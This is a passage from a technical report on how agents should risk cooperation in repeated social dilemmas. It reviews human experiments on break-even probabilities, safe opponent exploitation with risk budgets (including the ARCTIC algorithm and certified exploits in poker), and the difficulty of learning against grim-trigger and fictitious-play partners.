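The remaining participants chose other strategies. Nearly half did so at δ = 0.95, though only 36 people took part. The share playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat is well above p* in the four games where p* is below 1/2, and well below it in the other two. Suspicious reciprocators are most common where cooperation is already a poor choice, so they rarely change the decision in these games.

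Breitmoser disputes this picture, arguing that most experienced players randomise after a one-sided defection, as in his equilibrium, instead of following a fixed rule. If so, a betrayal would end cooperation less often than grim trigger implies. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies (unconditional cooperation and the four in the table, counting grim trigger and tit-for-tat separately) reproduce every choice in 79% of the play in games longer than two rounds, once people have played four games. Many of those games were still short, which makes an exact match easier, but the five strategies also account for most of the play in the longer ones.

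Knowing a partner's personal characteristics doesn't improve the estimate much. In games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the survey found no robust effect of gender, risk aversion, patience, intelligence, altruism or economic training on cooperation. Past behaviour was more informative. People who had cooperated at the start of their first game were about 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of later games.

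### Experiments that change the sucker's payoff

The lower threshold doesn't depend on S, the sucker's payoff, so an experiment that changes only S can test whether fear of being exploited affects behaviour. Spagnolo and colleagues ran games of this kind, including two from the previous section that differ only in ℓ and have a p* of 0.33 and 0.80. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that changing S affected how much people cooperated, but the survey's data include only 20 people for each of these two games.

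Andres repeated the comparison in 2022 with 132 students in Potsdam. Students earned 90 points each for mutual cooperation, 80 each for mutual defection and 100 for exploiting a cooperator. The sucker's payoff was either 70 or 0, which gives the same two values of p*. Each student played five games, always with a new partner. Some pairs could exchange messages for a minute before each game. In the first and last games, the students also stated how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate in the first round.

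| Condition | p* | Average stated belief, first and last game | First-round cooperation, first and last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, S = 70 | 0.33 | 55%, 41% | 53%, 53% |
| No messages, S = 0 | 0.80 | 35%, 16% | 36%, 19% |
| Messages, S = 70 | 0.33 | 82%, 82% | 90%, 100% |
| Messages, S = 0 | 0.80 | 85%, 69% | 87%, 70% |

By the last game, the lower sucker's payoff had significantly reduced cooperation both with and without messages. Neither difference was statistically significant in the first game, which fits the survey's finding that payoffs matter more to experienced players.

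Without messages, students' average beliefs matched their choices well. When S was 70, they put the chance of their partner cooperating, on average, above the 33% needed to justify cooperating themselves, and about half cooperated. When S was 0, their average belief was far below the 80% needed, and most defected. The stated beliefs were also fairly accurate. They were never more than a few points too high, and the largest errors were underestimates when S was 70.

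With messages and S = 0, students' average belief that their partner would cooperate fell to 69% by the last game, below the required 80%, yet 70% of students still cooperated. The average may combine confident students who cooperated with pessimistic ones who defected. The stated beliefs may also be unreliable, because students reported them after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy. Someone who had just cooperated could have reported a high number to justify that choice.

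### When people know the partner will reciprocate

If doubt about the partner were the only obstacle, people should play almost perfectly once that doubt is gone. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) tested this in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having people play against a computer program that used grim trigger. Participants knew the program's strategy, had to pass a quiz on it, and saw its next move before choosing their own.

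The payoffs gave g = 1 and ℓ = 1/3. With these values, the best policy against a partner certain to play grim trigger is to cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below 0.5. Each participant played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7. One group was 100 university students, and another was 149 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

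As δ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% to 76% among the students and from 26% to 74% among the online workers. Duffy and colleagues used the survey's estimates to predict that cooperation with human partners would rise over the same range from 46% to 56% for beginners and from 16% to 63% after 25 games. Removing doubt about the partner therefore seems to make people respond more strongly to the length of the game. But part of the difference may be because the participants in this experiment saw six different values of δ, which could have drawn their attention to it, while the survey used data only from before any change in δ.

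Even so, about a quarter of the participants defected in the first round at δ = 0.7, when they had nothing to fear from their partner. At δ = 0.4, more than half cooperated although defecting would have earned them more. Only 2% of the students and 1% of the online workers made the best choice in every round of every game. In another group of students, who faced values of δ up to 0.85, the figure was 3%.

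Two kinds of mistake matter to an agent trying to identify its partner's strategy. About half of the students cooperated at least once after they had defected in the same game, which can never help against grim trigger. Others cooperated at first, then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last, and this became more common with experience. An agent that treats one defection as proof of a hostile partner will therefore misjudge some people who had been willing to cooperate.

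### Groups and communication

An agent with more than one partner may need several of them to cooperate at once. Boczoń and colleagues tested whether p* still predicts behaviour in such groups. In their main games, cooperation succeeded only if everyone cooperated, and δ was 0.75. If each of the other N − 1 players cooperates independently with probability p, they all do so with probability p^(N − 1). For example, three partners who are each 69% likely to cooperate will all cooperate only 33% of the time. The break-even probability for each partner therefore rises with group size.

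The experiment varied the group size and the cost of cooperating, so that different games had the same p* per partner. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five of 20 games.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | p* per partner | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

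In later rounds, cooperation rates were similar in the two games with the lower p* and much higher than in the other two games. First-round cooperation was less predictable. When cooperating cost only $1, many people tried it even though their group was likely to fail. In the ten-player game, 36% cooperated in the first round, but in the last five games nobody had all nine partners cooperate in the same round. A designer who estimates p from first-round moves in a large group could therefore greatly overestimate it.

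Requiring fewer cooperators didn't solve the problem. In another version, everyone in a group of four benefited if any two cooperated. Groups reached that target in 26% of rounds, while pairs who both had to cooperate did so in 36%, probably because each player in a group would prefer that two of the others cooperate.

People adjusted faster when their group shrank than when it grew. When groups shrank from four players to two halfway through a session, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% in the next game. When pairs became groups of four, cooperation stayed near 60% at first and took several games to fall, reaching 17% by the end. An estimate based on a partner's recent behaviour can therefore be out of date if the game has just become riskier.

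Communication changed behaviour far more than any of these adjustments. In the four-player game with a cost of $9, letting players chat before each game raised first-round cooperation from 3.5% to 99%, and later cooperation from 0.6% to 81%. The payoffs and δ were the same, so p* was still 0.69, but partners were more likely to reach it. When agents can talk, a designer can still use p* as the required probability, but should not use it to predict how many partners will cooperate.

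Chat had much less effect when Boczoń and colleagues lowered δ to 0.5, the lower threshold for this game, where p* is 1. Cooperation was 30% in the first round and fell to 4% in later rounds.

### Other people, larger stakes and software

These results give a designer a reasonable starting estimate for human partners who play for small amounts and can see each other's moves. Most participants were students, and other people may behave differently. At δ = 0.1, the online workers who played against grim trigger cooperated more than twice as often as the students, with the same instructions and payoffs.

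The amounts at stake were often tiny. In the 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, a point was worth $0.006, so a player who cooperated with a defector earned about 8 cents less than under mutual defection. The experiments don't show whether people would take the same risk if a betrayal could cost them their savings. Very long games are also rare in the data. The average game in the survey lasted about three rounds, and only one of the 32 treatments had a δ above 0.9.

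The human figures are even weaker evidence about software agents. Boczoń and colleagues found that one type of pricing algorithm, which learns only from its own past experience, cooperated about as often as people did in games with the same p*. That result doesn't extend to every program, because developers can build or train programs to play very different strategies in the same game. For example, the language models in Piche and colleagues' experiments ranged from greedy to overly cooperative.

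A designer with no evidence about the particular program can still check whether p* is below a pessimistic guess of the share of programs that reciprocate. In the running example at δ = 0.9, a guess of 10% is enough to justify cooperating, but it would not be if ℓ were 10.

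## Choosing how much to risk and how fast to raise it

The break-even probability applies when cooperation is all or nothing, but an agent can start by risking a little and risk more as its winnings grow. A designer then has to set a risk budget, the payoff the agent is still willing to lose (Roman and colleagues call it risk capital), and decide how quickly the agent should use it. From here on, ε is the starting budget, which limits the agent's total expected loss over the whole interaction, not its average loss per round.

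### Risking only what the agent has won

The basic rule comes from research on poker and other two-player zero-sum games. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent its security value but may win little from a weak opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed how to win more without giving up that guarantee. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

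In their solution, the agent risks only what the opponent has already given away. An opponent gives a "gift" when it plays a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent earns more than its security value at no risk.

Many mistakes aren't gifts. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, random play is the only equilibrium strategy and earns an average of zero even against an opponent that always plays Rock. The agent can easily beat that opponent, but only if it first takes a risk by playing Paper more often. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an opponent that played it would be giving a gift.

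Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, works like this:

- The agent starts with a budget of zero.
- In each round, it considers only strategies whose worst-case expected loss is within the budget. From these it picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent.
- After the round, it adds its expected payoff to the budget and subtracts its security value.

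As *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) summarizes the result, the agent's expected loss never exceeds the expected gain it has already made.

An agent that randomises must update its budget in expectation because it can avoid a loss by luck. If it cooperates with probability 0.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its partner defects, it must deduct 0.05 from its budget even if it happened to defect that time. Otherwise it could keep taking the same risk until it happened to cooperate and took the loss. In poker, where the opponent's cards may stay hidden, the agent also has to assume the least favourable explanation of the moves it saw.

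An agent can also build up its budget before it takes any risk. In another of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy until its budget covers the worst-case loss from playing the full best response to its model, then switches to that response.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier method also adjusts the budget after each round, but adds a small allowance each time. In the version that Damer and Gini describe, the allowance is 1/n in round n. The average allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing, to 5.2 after 100 rounds and 7.5 after 1,000. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a total allowance of 5.2 would be enough for 20 rounds of cooperating with a defector. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule has no such allowance, so its guarantee holds for games of any length.

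Before an agent can use the rule in a social dilemma, the designer has to change it by adding a starting budget. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects gets T instead of P whenever its partner cooperates, so any cooperation by the partner counts as a gift worth 3/4. But an agent with a budget of zero never cooperates first. If it meets a copy of itself, or a reciprocating partner that waits for the other side to cooperate first, both defect forever.

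In some games, a budget doesn't restrain the agent. Damer and Gini describe games in which the opponent has a punishing move that gives the agent the same bad result whatever the agent does. All the agent's strategies then have the same worst case, so even a budget of zero rules none of them out. The agent plays the best response to its prediction, however unreliable that prediction is.

Their own method lets a designer set both the usual limit on the worst-case loss and the probability that the opponent will behave as predicted instead of choosing its best reply to the agent. The designer can then guard separately against an opponent that wants to harm the agent and one that only wants to profit from it.

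### How a small budget could grow

Proposition 5 of Roman and colleagues works out how fast a small starting budget could grow if the agent reinvests what it wins.

Let α_t be the probability that the agent cooperates in round t. If its partner defects, the agent's expected loss in that round is α_t(P − S). The agent can take this risk only if the loss is at most ε plus its total winnings above its security value so far.

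With their suspicious partner, which answers each round's cooperation a round later, the agent wins at most d times α_{t−1} above its security value in round t, where d is a constant. If it wins exactly that much and always cooperates as much as its budget allows,

α_t = [ε + d(α_1 + … + α_{t−2})] / (P − S).

Subtracting the same formula for the previous round leaves

α_t = α_{t−1} + Cα_{t−2}, where C = d/(P − S).

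C compares what an act of cooperation brings back with what the agent risked on it. After the first few rounds, the agent's cooperation grows each round by a factor of

Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2.

If C is 1, each term is the sum of the previous two, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and the growth factor Φ is the golden ratio, about 1.62. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a defecting agent gains T − P = 3/4 when its partner cooperates. Using this gain as d gives C = 3 and Φ ≈ 2.30.

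In the proposition, the wait for full cooperation is log(1/ε)/log Φ rounds, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 that is 6 rounds. Reducing ε to 0.0001 makes the budget a hundred times smaller but only doubles the wait, to 12 rounds. This slow growth in the wait is the basis for the claim that giving up a little safety allows nearly full cooperation in a long game.

The printed proof mistakenly starts the sequence at ε. The formula gives ε/(P − S), which is four times as large in this example, but the difference has little effect. Starting from 0.04, the agent cooperates with probabilities of 0.04, 0.04, 0.16, 0.28 and 0.76 in the first five rounds, and with certainty in the sixth.

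The assumptions matter more. The proposition leaves out discounting and gives only a minimum for the agent's loss. The loss equals that minimum if the agent's surplus in each round is exactly d times its cooperation in the previous round.

### Charging the agent for its stakes

With d = 3/4, the formula credits the agent with the benefit of its partner's cooperation but doesn't charge it for its own. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability α while its partner cooperates with probability β expects to earn

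(3/4)β − (1/4)α

above its security value. Leaving out the second term makes the budget grow too fast.

The table shows what happens when the agent has to cover its stakes from its budget. This check and the calculations based on it are original to this report. The partner defects in the first round, then cooperates with the probability the agent used in the previous round. The agent starts with a budget of 0.01 and always stakes as much as it can.

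| Round | Budget before the round | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 36% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| 7 | 0.27 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 8% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 100% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% |

The agent spends its whole budget in round 1 and gets back three times as much in round 2. Its budget therefore triples every two rounds, growing by a factor of 1.73 per round instead of 2.30. Mutual cooperation starts after nine rounds. The agent could avoid switching back and forth by spreading its first stakes over two rounds, but its budget wouldn't grow any faster.

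Proposition 5 gives the same answer if d is the surplus after stakes. When cooperation rises smoothly by a factor of 1.73 per round, that surplus is about 0.32 times the previous round's cooperation. Putting d = 0.32 into the formula for Φ gives 1.73 again. So the formula is correct, but a designer who uses T − P for d will expect cooperation too soon.

In other games, the budget grows every two rounds by a factor of (T − P)/(P − S), or (1 + g)/ℓ, while both players rarely cooperate. In the Stag Hunt it doubles at first. If T − P is less than P − S, the budget doesn't grow, because each stake brings back less than the agent risked. This condition is equivalent to T + S < 2P, under which a partner can also exploit tit-for-tat repeatedly. With g = 1/2 and ℓ = 10, for example, the agent gets back only 15% of each stake, so a small starting budget shrinks to nothing even if the partner always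 reciprocates and the game never ends.

### What the partner can see

Roman and colleagues also assume that the partner can see the agent's probability of cooperating. A partner that saw a 4% chance could respond by cooperating with the same probability. But in an ordinary repeated game, players see only each other's moves, so the partner would usually see the agent defect.

Suspicious tit-for-tat, which copies actual moves, behaves exactly like a constant defector until the agent first cooperates. Against a constant defector, the agent loses 0.25 each time it cooperates. To keep its total expected loss within 0.01, it can cooperate at most 0.04 times on average over the whole game, so the chance that it ever cooperates is at most 4%. The same limit applies against suspicious tit-for-tat, so in at least 96% of games both players defect from beginning to end, however long the game lasts.

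In general, the chance of ever reaching cooperation with such a partner is at most ε/(P − S). The exponential growth in Proposition 5 therefore requires a partner that can observe small amounts of cooperation. Programs that can read each other's code might meet this condition. So might agents that can cooperate on part of a task, because each can see how much of the work the other has done.

### The ARCTIC algorithm

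Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, ARCTIC, named after their paper. An ARCTIC agent holds two beliefs about its partner. The adversarial belief is that the partner will do whatever hurts the agent most. The cooperative belief is that the partner will cooperate from the next round on if the agent's probability of cooperating now is at least x, and will defect otherwise.

The agent gives the cooperative belief a weight of ε and the adversarial belief a weight of 1 − ε, then plays its best response to the mixture. After each round, it updates ε by adding its expected payoff and subtracting its security value, capping ε at 1. The agent therefore becomes more trusting when its partner cooperates, and less trusting when it cooperates and its partner defects. An agent with a large budget can tolerate an occasional defection.

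By default, ε starts at zero. In the simulations, 5% of actions were random, and these random actions can supply the first gifts. Roman and colleagues also tried starting at ε = 1, which made trained ARCTIC agents cooperate more with each other and lose only slightly more to defectors.

In ARCTIC, ε is both a budget and a degree of belief, and an agent that acts on the belief can exceed the budget. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9, an agent that cooperates fully risks 0.25 now. If the cooperative belief is true, its partner's cooperation will be worth 3/4 per round, or 6.75 in discounted total. Under Roman and colleagues' condition, full cooperation is a best response once 6.75ε is at least 0.25, which requires an ε of only 0.037. An agent that has won 0.037 can therefore risk nearly seven times that amount. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, it could cooperate with a probability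 of at most 15%.

The safety proof allows this because the permitted loss is ε times the range of possible payoffs, and the discounted total at δ = 0.9 can range from 0 to 10. A designer who wants the stricter guarantee can add a cap that keeps α(P − S) within the budget in every round. The cap would make the agent slower to cooperate, and with a partner that sees only moves, it would bring back the 4% problem.

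### What a cautious start costs

The less patient an agent is, the more it loses from delay. If an agent earned nothing above its security value for nine rounds and then cooperated fully, it would lose about 9% of the gain from cooperation at δ = 0.99 and about 61% at δ = 0.9. The agent in the table above loses slightly less because it earns some of that gain before it cooperates fully.

A designer could instead accept a larger possible loss from the start. The next table compares four starting budgets in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same mirroring partner. The gain is the discounted surplus as a share of what immediate and permanent mutual cooperation would earn. At δ = 0.9, each budget has a higher expected payoff than the one in the previous row if the probability of a reciprocating partner exceeds the value in the last column. The first row is compared with always defecting.

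| Starting budget | Rounds before mutual cooperation | Gain at δ = 0.9 | Gain at δ = 0.99 | Worth it if the partner is more likely to reciprocate than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 45% | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.09 | 5 | 66% | 96.0% | 7% |
| 0.25 (one full stake) | 3 | 77% | 97.5% | 22% |
| 0.50 (two full stakes) | 1 | 85% | 98.5% | 37% |

At δ = 0.99, the cautious agent gives up only 6 percentage points of the gain compared with the boldest agent, and the most it can lose is one-fiftieth as much. This supports Roman and colleagues' claim for long games. At δ = 0.9, the cautious agent gives up 40 points. If an agent thinks its partner is at least 37% likely to reciprocate, it does best to risk two full stakes immediately.

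The smallest budget, 0.01, makes sense for an agent that thinks its partner is very unlikely to reciprocate but isn't certain. At δ = 0.9, it is the best of the four budgets if between 0.4% and 7% of partners reciprocate. Below that range, even 0.01 is too much to risk.

A designer may still prefer a small budget if the agent will meet many hostile partners, or if its owner can't absorb a larger loss. But the two smaller budgets work as shown only if the partner can see how likely the agent was to cooperate. With a budget of at least one full stake, the agent can cooperate in the first round, so a partner that copies actual moves will cooperate in return. An agent with exactly one stake must then defect in round 2, before it has seen the partner's reply. A second stake avoids this defection, which a less forgiving partner might punish.

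### Starting with smaller stakes

People who don't trust each other usually place a trial order or lend a small sum, rather than cooperate with a probability of 4%. Keeping the stake small also limits the possible loss, and the partner can see the order or loan.

*Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), by the economist Joel Watson, models partnerships in which the stakes can rise over time and neither side knows whether the other wants to cooperate or betray. In *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment* (1998), the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy called raise-the-stakes. A player using it starts with a small investment and increases it if the partner matches it. If the partner invests less, the player drops to the partner's level.

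When each side chooses how much to contribute, as in Roberts and Sherratt's model, the arithmetic can be the same as in the nine-round example. If costs and benefits rise in proportion to the contribution, contributing 4% of the full amount has the same expected cost and benefit as cooperating 4% of the time. But the partner can see a 4% contribution and match it, so cooperation can grow without either side seeing the other's intentions.

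Growth is faster if the two sides agree on a common stake. Suppose they divide a deal into 100 equal parts and play the cooperative game on only a few of them, defecting on the rest. Each round of mutual cooperation then earns R − P on the chosen parts, while the agent has risked P − S on them. An agent that always reinvests everything multiplies its budget each round by

1 + (R − P)/(P − S) = 1 + 1/ℓ.

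In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the budget triples every round instead of every two rounds. Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 0.01, and its partner again defects in the first round. If the agent risks half its budget in that round and all of it in each later round, mutual cooperation on the whole deal begins in the sixth round. At δ = 0.9, the agent earns 64% of the possible gain, compared with 45% when it raises its probability of cooperating, and it still can't lose more than 0.01.

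A common stake also lets the budget grow in games where T + S < 2P, because the players earn R on the small stake instead of taking turns at S and T. But growth is slow when ℓ is high. Raising the budget from 4% of a full stake to a full one takes 3 rounds of mutual cooperation if ℓ is 1/2 and 34 rounds if ℓ is 10. At δ = 0.9, everything after those 34 rounds is worth less than 3% of the total, so starting small does little to help an impatient agent when ℓ is that high.

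Cooperation at small stakes is poor evidence of a partner's goodwill, even over several rounds. If the stake is about to triple, a partner that plans to betray the agent gains more by waiting. With g = 1/2, this is true for any partner whose δ is above 0.11. A selfish partner may therefore cooperate until the stakes stop rising and then betray the agent. The agent is still safe, because it never risks more than it has won plus ε.

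### A game in which trust earns no return

The growth argument depends on cooperation benefiting both sides. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other gets the opposite.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) uses this game to study an agent that has a prediction of its opponent's strategy but doesn't know whether to trust it. The paper measures how far the agent's payoff falls short of what it could have earned by knowing the opponent's true strategy. The largest shortfall is called the missed opportunity when the prediction is correct, and the risk when the prediction can be wrong.

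An agent that ignores the prediction and chooses at random averages 0, which is up to 1 less than it could have got, whether or not the prediction is correct. An agent that fully follows the prediction does as well as it could have if the prediction is correct, but if the prediction is wrong, the agent can get −1 instead of 1, a shortfall of 2.

If the agent follows the prediction with probability λ and otherwise plays at random, the missed opportunity is 1 − λ and the risk is 1 + λ, which always add up to 2. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy does better. To miss at most 1 − λ when told that the opponent always plays tails, the agent must play heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If the opponent instead always plays heads, the agent falls short by at least 1 + λ.

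Li and colleagues extend the analysis to other one-round games, including ones that aren't zero-sum. In their general upper bound on risk, trusting the prediction adds less risk when the opponent's possible strategies are close together. For example, if every plausible opponent plays heads between 60% and 70% of the time, a wrong prediction can't do much harm.

In a round of matching pennies, an agent that follows the prediction with probability λ can gain or lose up to λ relative to the security value of zero. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a stake of 0.25 returns 0.75 in the next round if the partner reciprocates. The partner also has a reason to keep reciprocating, because it earns more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In matching pennies, the opponent loses whatever the agent wins, so a competent opponent will change its strategy as soon as it notices.

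Safe exploitation can still be useful in zero-sum games. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a learning agent can exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk" by combining a safe strategy with a standard learning method. But the agent can do this only while the opponent keeps playing badly.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

Recent work has made safe exploitation more practical by checking the agent's finished strategy directly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, argue that earlier guarantees depend on how an algorithm builds its response, so they can weaken when the agent's model of its opponent is wrong. In their method, the agent computes how much the best possible opponent could win against the exact strategy it is about to play, and doesn't play that strategy if the amount is over a set limit. This keeps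 the agent's expected loss within the limit even when its model is wrong, though it may miss a chance to win more.

The agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts its opponent's moves. It treats a pattern in those moves as a habit only when the evidence is strong enough to rule out chance. It then looks for a strategy that exploits the confirmed habits while allowing for the possibility that the opponent may drop them.

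Li and Huang tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, against 24 programmed opponents over 800 hands each. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent averaged 0.209 chips per hand above the equilibrium result in the last fifth of the hands. A more cautious method, which waited for proof that a full response would make money, won 0.034.

A third method played a full best response to the same model half the time and a safe equilibrium strategy the other half. It won slightly more, 0.227 chips, but the best possible opponent could have taken 2.04 chips per hand from it, almost 14 times the budget. In separate tests against hostile opponents in three games, the certified agent stayed within its guarantee in all 36,000 hands, allowing for a small numerical tolerance.

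One of the hostile opponents played badly at first, then switched to the best reply once the agent began to exploit it, like a partner that cooperates until the stakes are high. Against this opponent, the certified agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same agent without a budget.

The guarantee is looser than Ganzfried and Sandholm's in that it limits the expected loss per hand regardless of what the agent has won. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand would permit an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. An agent that must keep its total loss within a fixed amount would need to shrink its budget as it lost.

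The agent's main limitation was how slowly it confirmed opponents' habits. Some opponents made many small mistakes instead of a few large ones, and confirming such a habit could take around a thousand observations. The agent began exploiting only 1 of 12 such opponents within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000.

Li and Huang studied only two-player zero-sum games small enough for a computer to find the worst case exactly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the check is much easier, because the agent only has to compare α(P − S) with its remaining budget. But learning about the partner can be harder, because an agent that always defects may learn nothing about its partner, while a poker player sees its opponent's habits even while playing safely.

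The check also requires the security value, which a designer may not be able to calculate in a large game. Jeary and Turrini propose using the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy instead, so that exploiting an opponent never lowers the payoff the agent was already guaranteed. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues for a similar relaxation, because strategies in complex games are often exploitable even when they are not designed to exploit anyone. For an agent in a social dilemma, the equivalent baseline for measuring losses is what it can reliably earn without the partner's cooperation. If the designer sets that baseline too low, the agent will count payoffs it could have earned anyway as winnings and risk more than it should.

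## Checking how the partner reacts to caution

The cautious openings in the previous section work when the partner responds only to what the agent does now. With other partners, the same openings can end cooperation permanently, or delay it until after the agent's budget runs out. A partner may also cooperate just often enough to keep the agent cooperating while taking most of the benefit for itself.

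### Partners that never forgive

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent that opens with a defection against grim trigger gets 1 in the first round and at most 1/4 in every later round. It keeps at most 15% of the gain from cooperation at δ = 0.9 and at most 1.5% at δ = 0.99, so a more patient agent loses a larger share of that gain by defecting first.

An agent with a starting budget of 0.01 loses a grim-trigger partner's cooperation in 96% of games because it rarely cooperates in the first round. A starting budget of one stake avoids this, since the agent can cooperate immediately and the 0.5 it wins covers the next stake.

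An agent can also lose this partner's cooperation by defecting to test whether it is an unconditional cooperator. In the running example, an agent that never runs this test gets 3/4 per round from either partner. After one defection, it can get 1 per round from the unconditional cooperator but only 1/4 from grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, the test raises the agent's expected payoff only if the partner is more than 63% likely to be an unconditional cooperator. In very long games, that threshold is 67%. An agent that doesn't want to exploit anyone can skip the test without giving up anything it wants.

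Powers and Shoham, who raised this problem, suggest two ways around it. One is to consider only partners that react to the agent's moves and not to their own, or that have some chance of making any move at any time. Tit-for-tat meets the first condition. Grim trigger with a one-round memory doesn't, because it keeps defecting in response to its own last defection.

The other way is to lower the target, so that the agent only has to do as well as anyone could after an arbitrary series of early moves. By that standard, an agent that has just lost grim trigger's cooperation is still playing optimally, since mutual defection is the best outcome left. The lower target makes guarantees possible, but it doesn't count the loss that a cautious opening can cause.

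Some partners forgive slowly. Powers and Shoham describe one that stops cooperating after a defection and then, each time the agent cooperates, has a small probability, f, of resuming cooperation. To distinguish it from a constant defector, the agent needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/f. If f is 1%, the partner takes 100 rounds on average to resume cooperating. In the running example, the agent loses 25 while it waits, as much as it gains from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation.

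Whether to wait depends on the expected number of rounds left, N. Each attempt costs ℓ and has a probability f of winning one unit in each of the N − 1 rounds that follow, so trying is worthwhile if

N > 1 + ℓ/f.

With ℓ = 1/2, the agent needs 1.5 rounds if the partner always forgives, 6 if it forgives 10% of the time and 51 if it forgives 1% of the time. With ℓ = 10, the agent needs 101 rounds even if the partner forgives 10% of the time.

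### A game in which any first move can be wrong

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that can risk losing one stake can keep a grim-trigger partner cooperating by never defecting first. Other games have no such harmless opening move. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

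| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two grim-trigger strategies. In one, he plays b1 until Alice plays a2, then switches to b3 forever. In the other, he plays b2 until she plays a1, then switches to b3 forever. Alice would get an average payoff of 2 against either strategy if she knew which one he was using.

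Alice doesn't know which version of Bob she faces, and her first move determines her long-run average. Suppose she opens with a1 with probability q and then repeats whichever move she opened with. Her long-run average is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q against the first version of Bob and 2 − q against the second. Raising q raises the first average and lowers the second, so the best average she can guarantee against both is 3/2, at q = 1/2.

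Alice could secure 1 per round against any partner by choosing between a1 and a2 at random in every round. So because she doesn't know Bob's convention, she loses half of what cooperation could add, however long the game lasts.

Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge that grim trigger may seem unrealistic between players with a common goal, but they note that an agent could reasonably retreat to a safe strategy if its partner's first moves were unexpected. A cautious agent may retreat in this way, which is also how two cautious agents can stall each other.

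### Partners that keep adapting

An agent that doesn't know its partner's strategy could try each of its own strategies for a while and keep the one that gets the highest reward. This works only if a trial of reasonable length shows what reward the strategy would get in the long run. De Farias and Megiddo built a 2003 learning algorithm on this assumption, and Loftin and Oliehoek restate it as a condition on the partner, calling partners that meet it "flexible".

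A partner is flexible if each of the agent's candidate strategies has a fixed long-run value that a trial reveals at a known rate, whatever happened before the trial. After s rounds of the trial, the expected gap between the average payoff and that value must be at most c/s^r, where c and r are the same for every history and r is greater than 1/4. With c = 1 and r = 1/2, for example, a 100-round trial estimates the value to within 0.1 on average.

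A partner playing tit-for-tat is flexible if the agent is choosing between always cooperating and always defecting, because the agent's earlier moves affect only the first round of a trial. A partner playing grim trigger is not flexible, because always cooperating earns the mutual-cooperation payoff R before the agent's first defection, but only S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, after it.

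Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, isn't flexible either. A player using it counts its partner's past moves and chooses the best reply to their frequencies. Suppose Bob does this in the game above, and Alice plays a1 for 1,000 rounds before switching to a2. Bob keeps playing b1 until a2 has become as common as a1, so Alice earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds after she switches. After a 500-round trial, a2 would look worthless, although it would eventually earn her 2 per round. A longer trial would fail in the same way if she had played a1 for long enough beforehand.

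In the Stag Hunt with the running payoffs, a fictitious-play partner cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in at least half of the past rounds. If a cautious agent opens with nine defections, it then has to cooperate alone for about nine rounds before its partner joins in. It loses 2.25 over those rounds, nine times a full stake, and gains nothing to offset the loss. An agent with a smaller budget runs out before the partner starts cooperating. Each additional opening defection adds another 0.25 to the budget the agent needs.

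### Why patience doesn't solve the problem

Loftin and Oliehoek next ask whether an agent can learn under a weaker assumption. They call a partner "open-ended" if the agent can always obtain a strategy's full long-run value by committing to that strategy forever, no matter what the agent did earlier. With such a partner, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, but recovery may take arbitrarily long. Fictitious play is open-ended in games where both players have the same payoffs, at least when each of the agent's candidate strategies repeats a single action.

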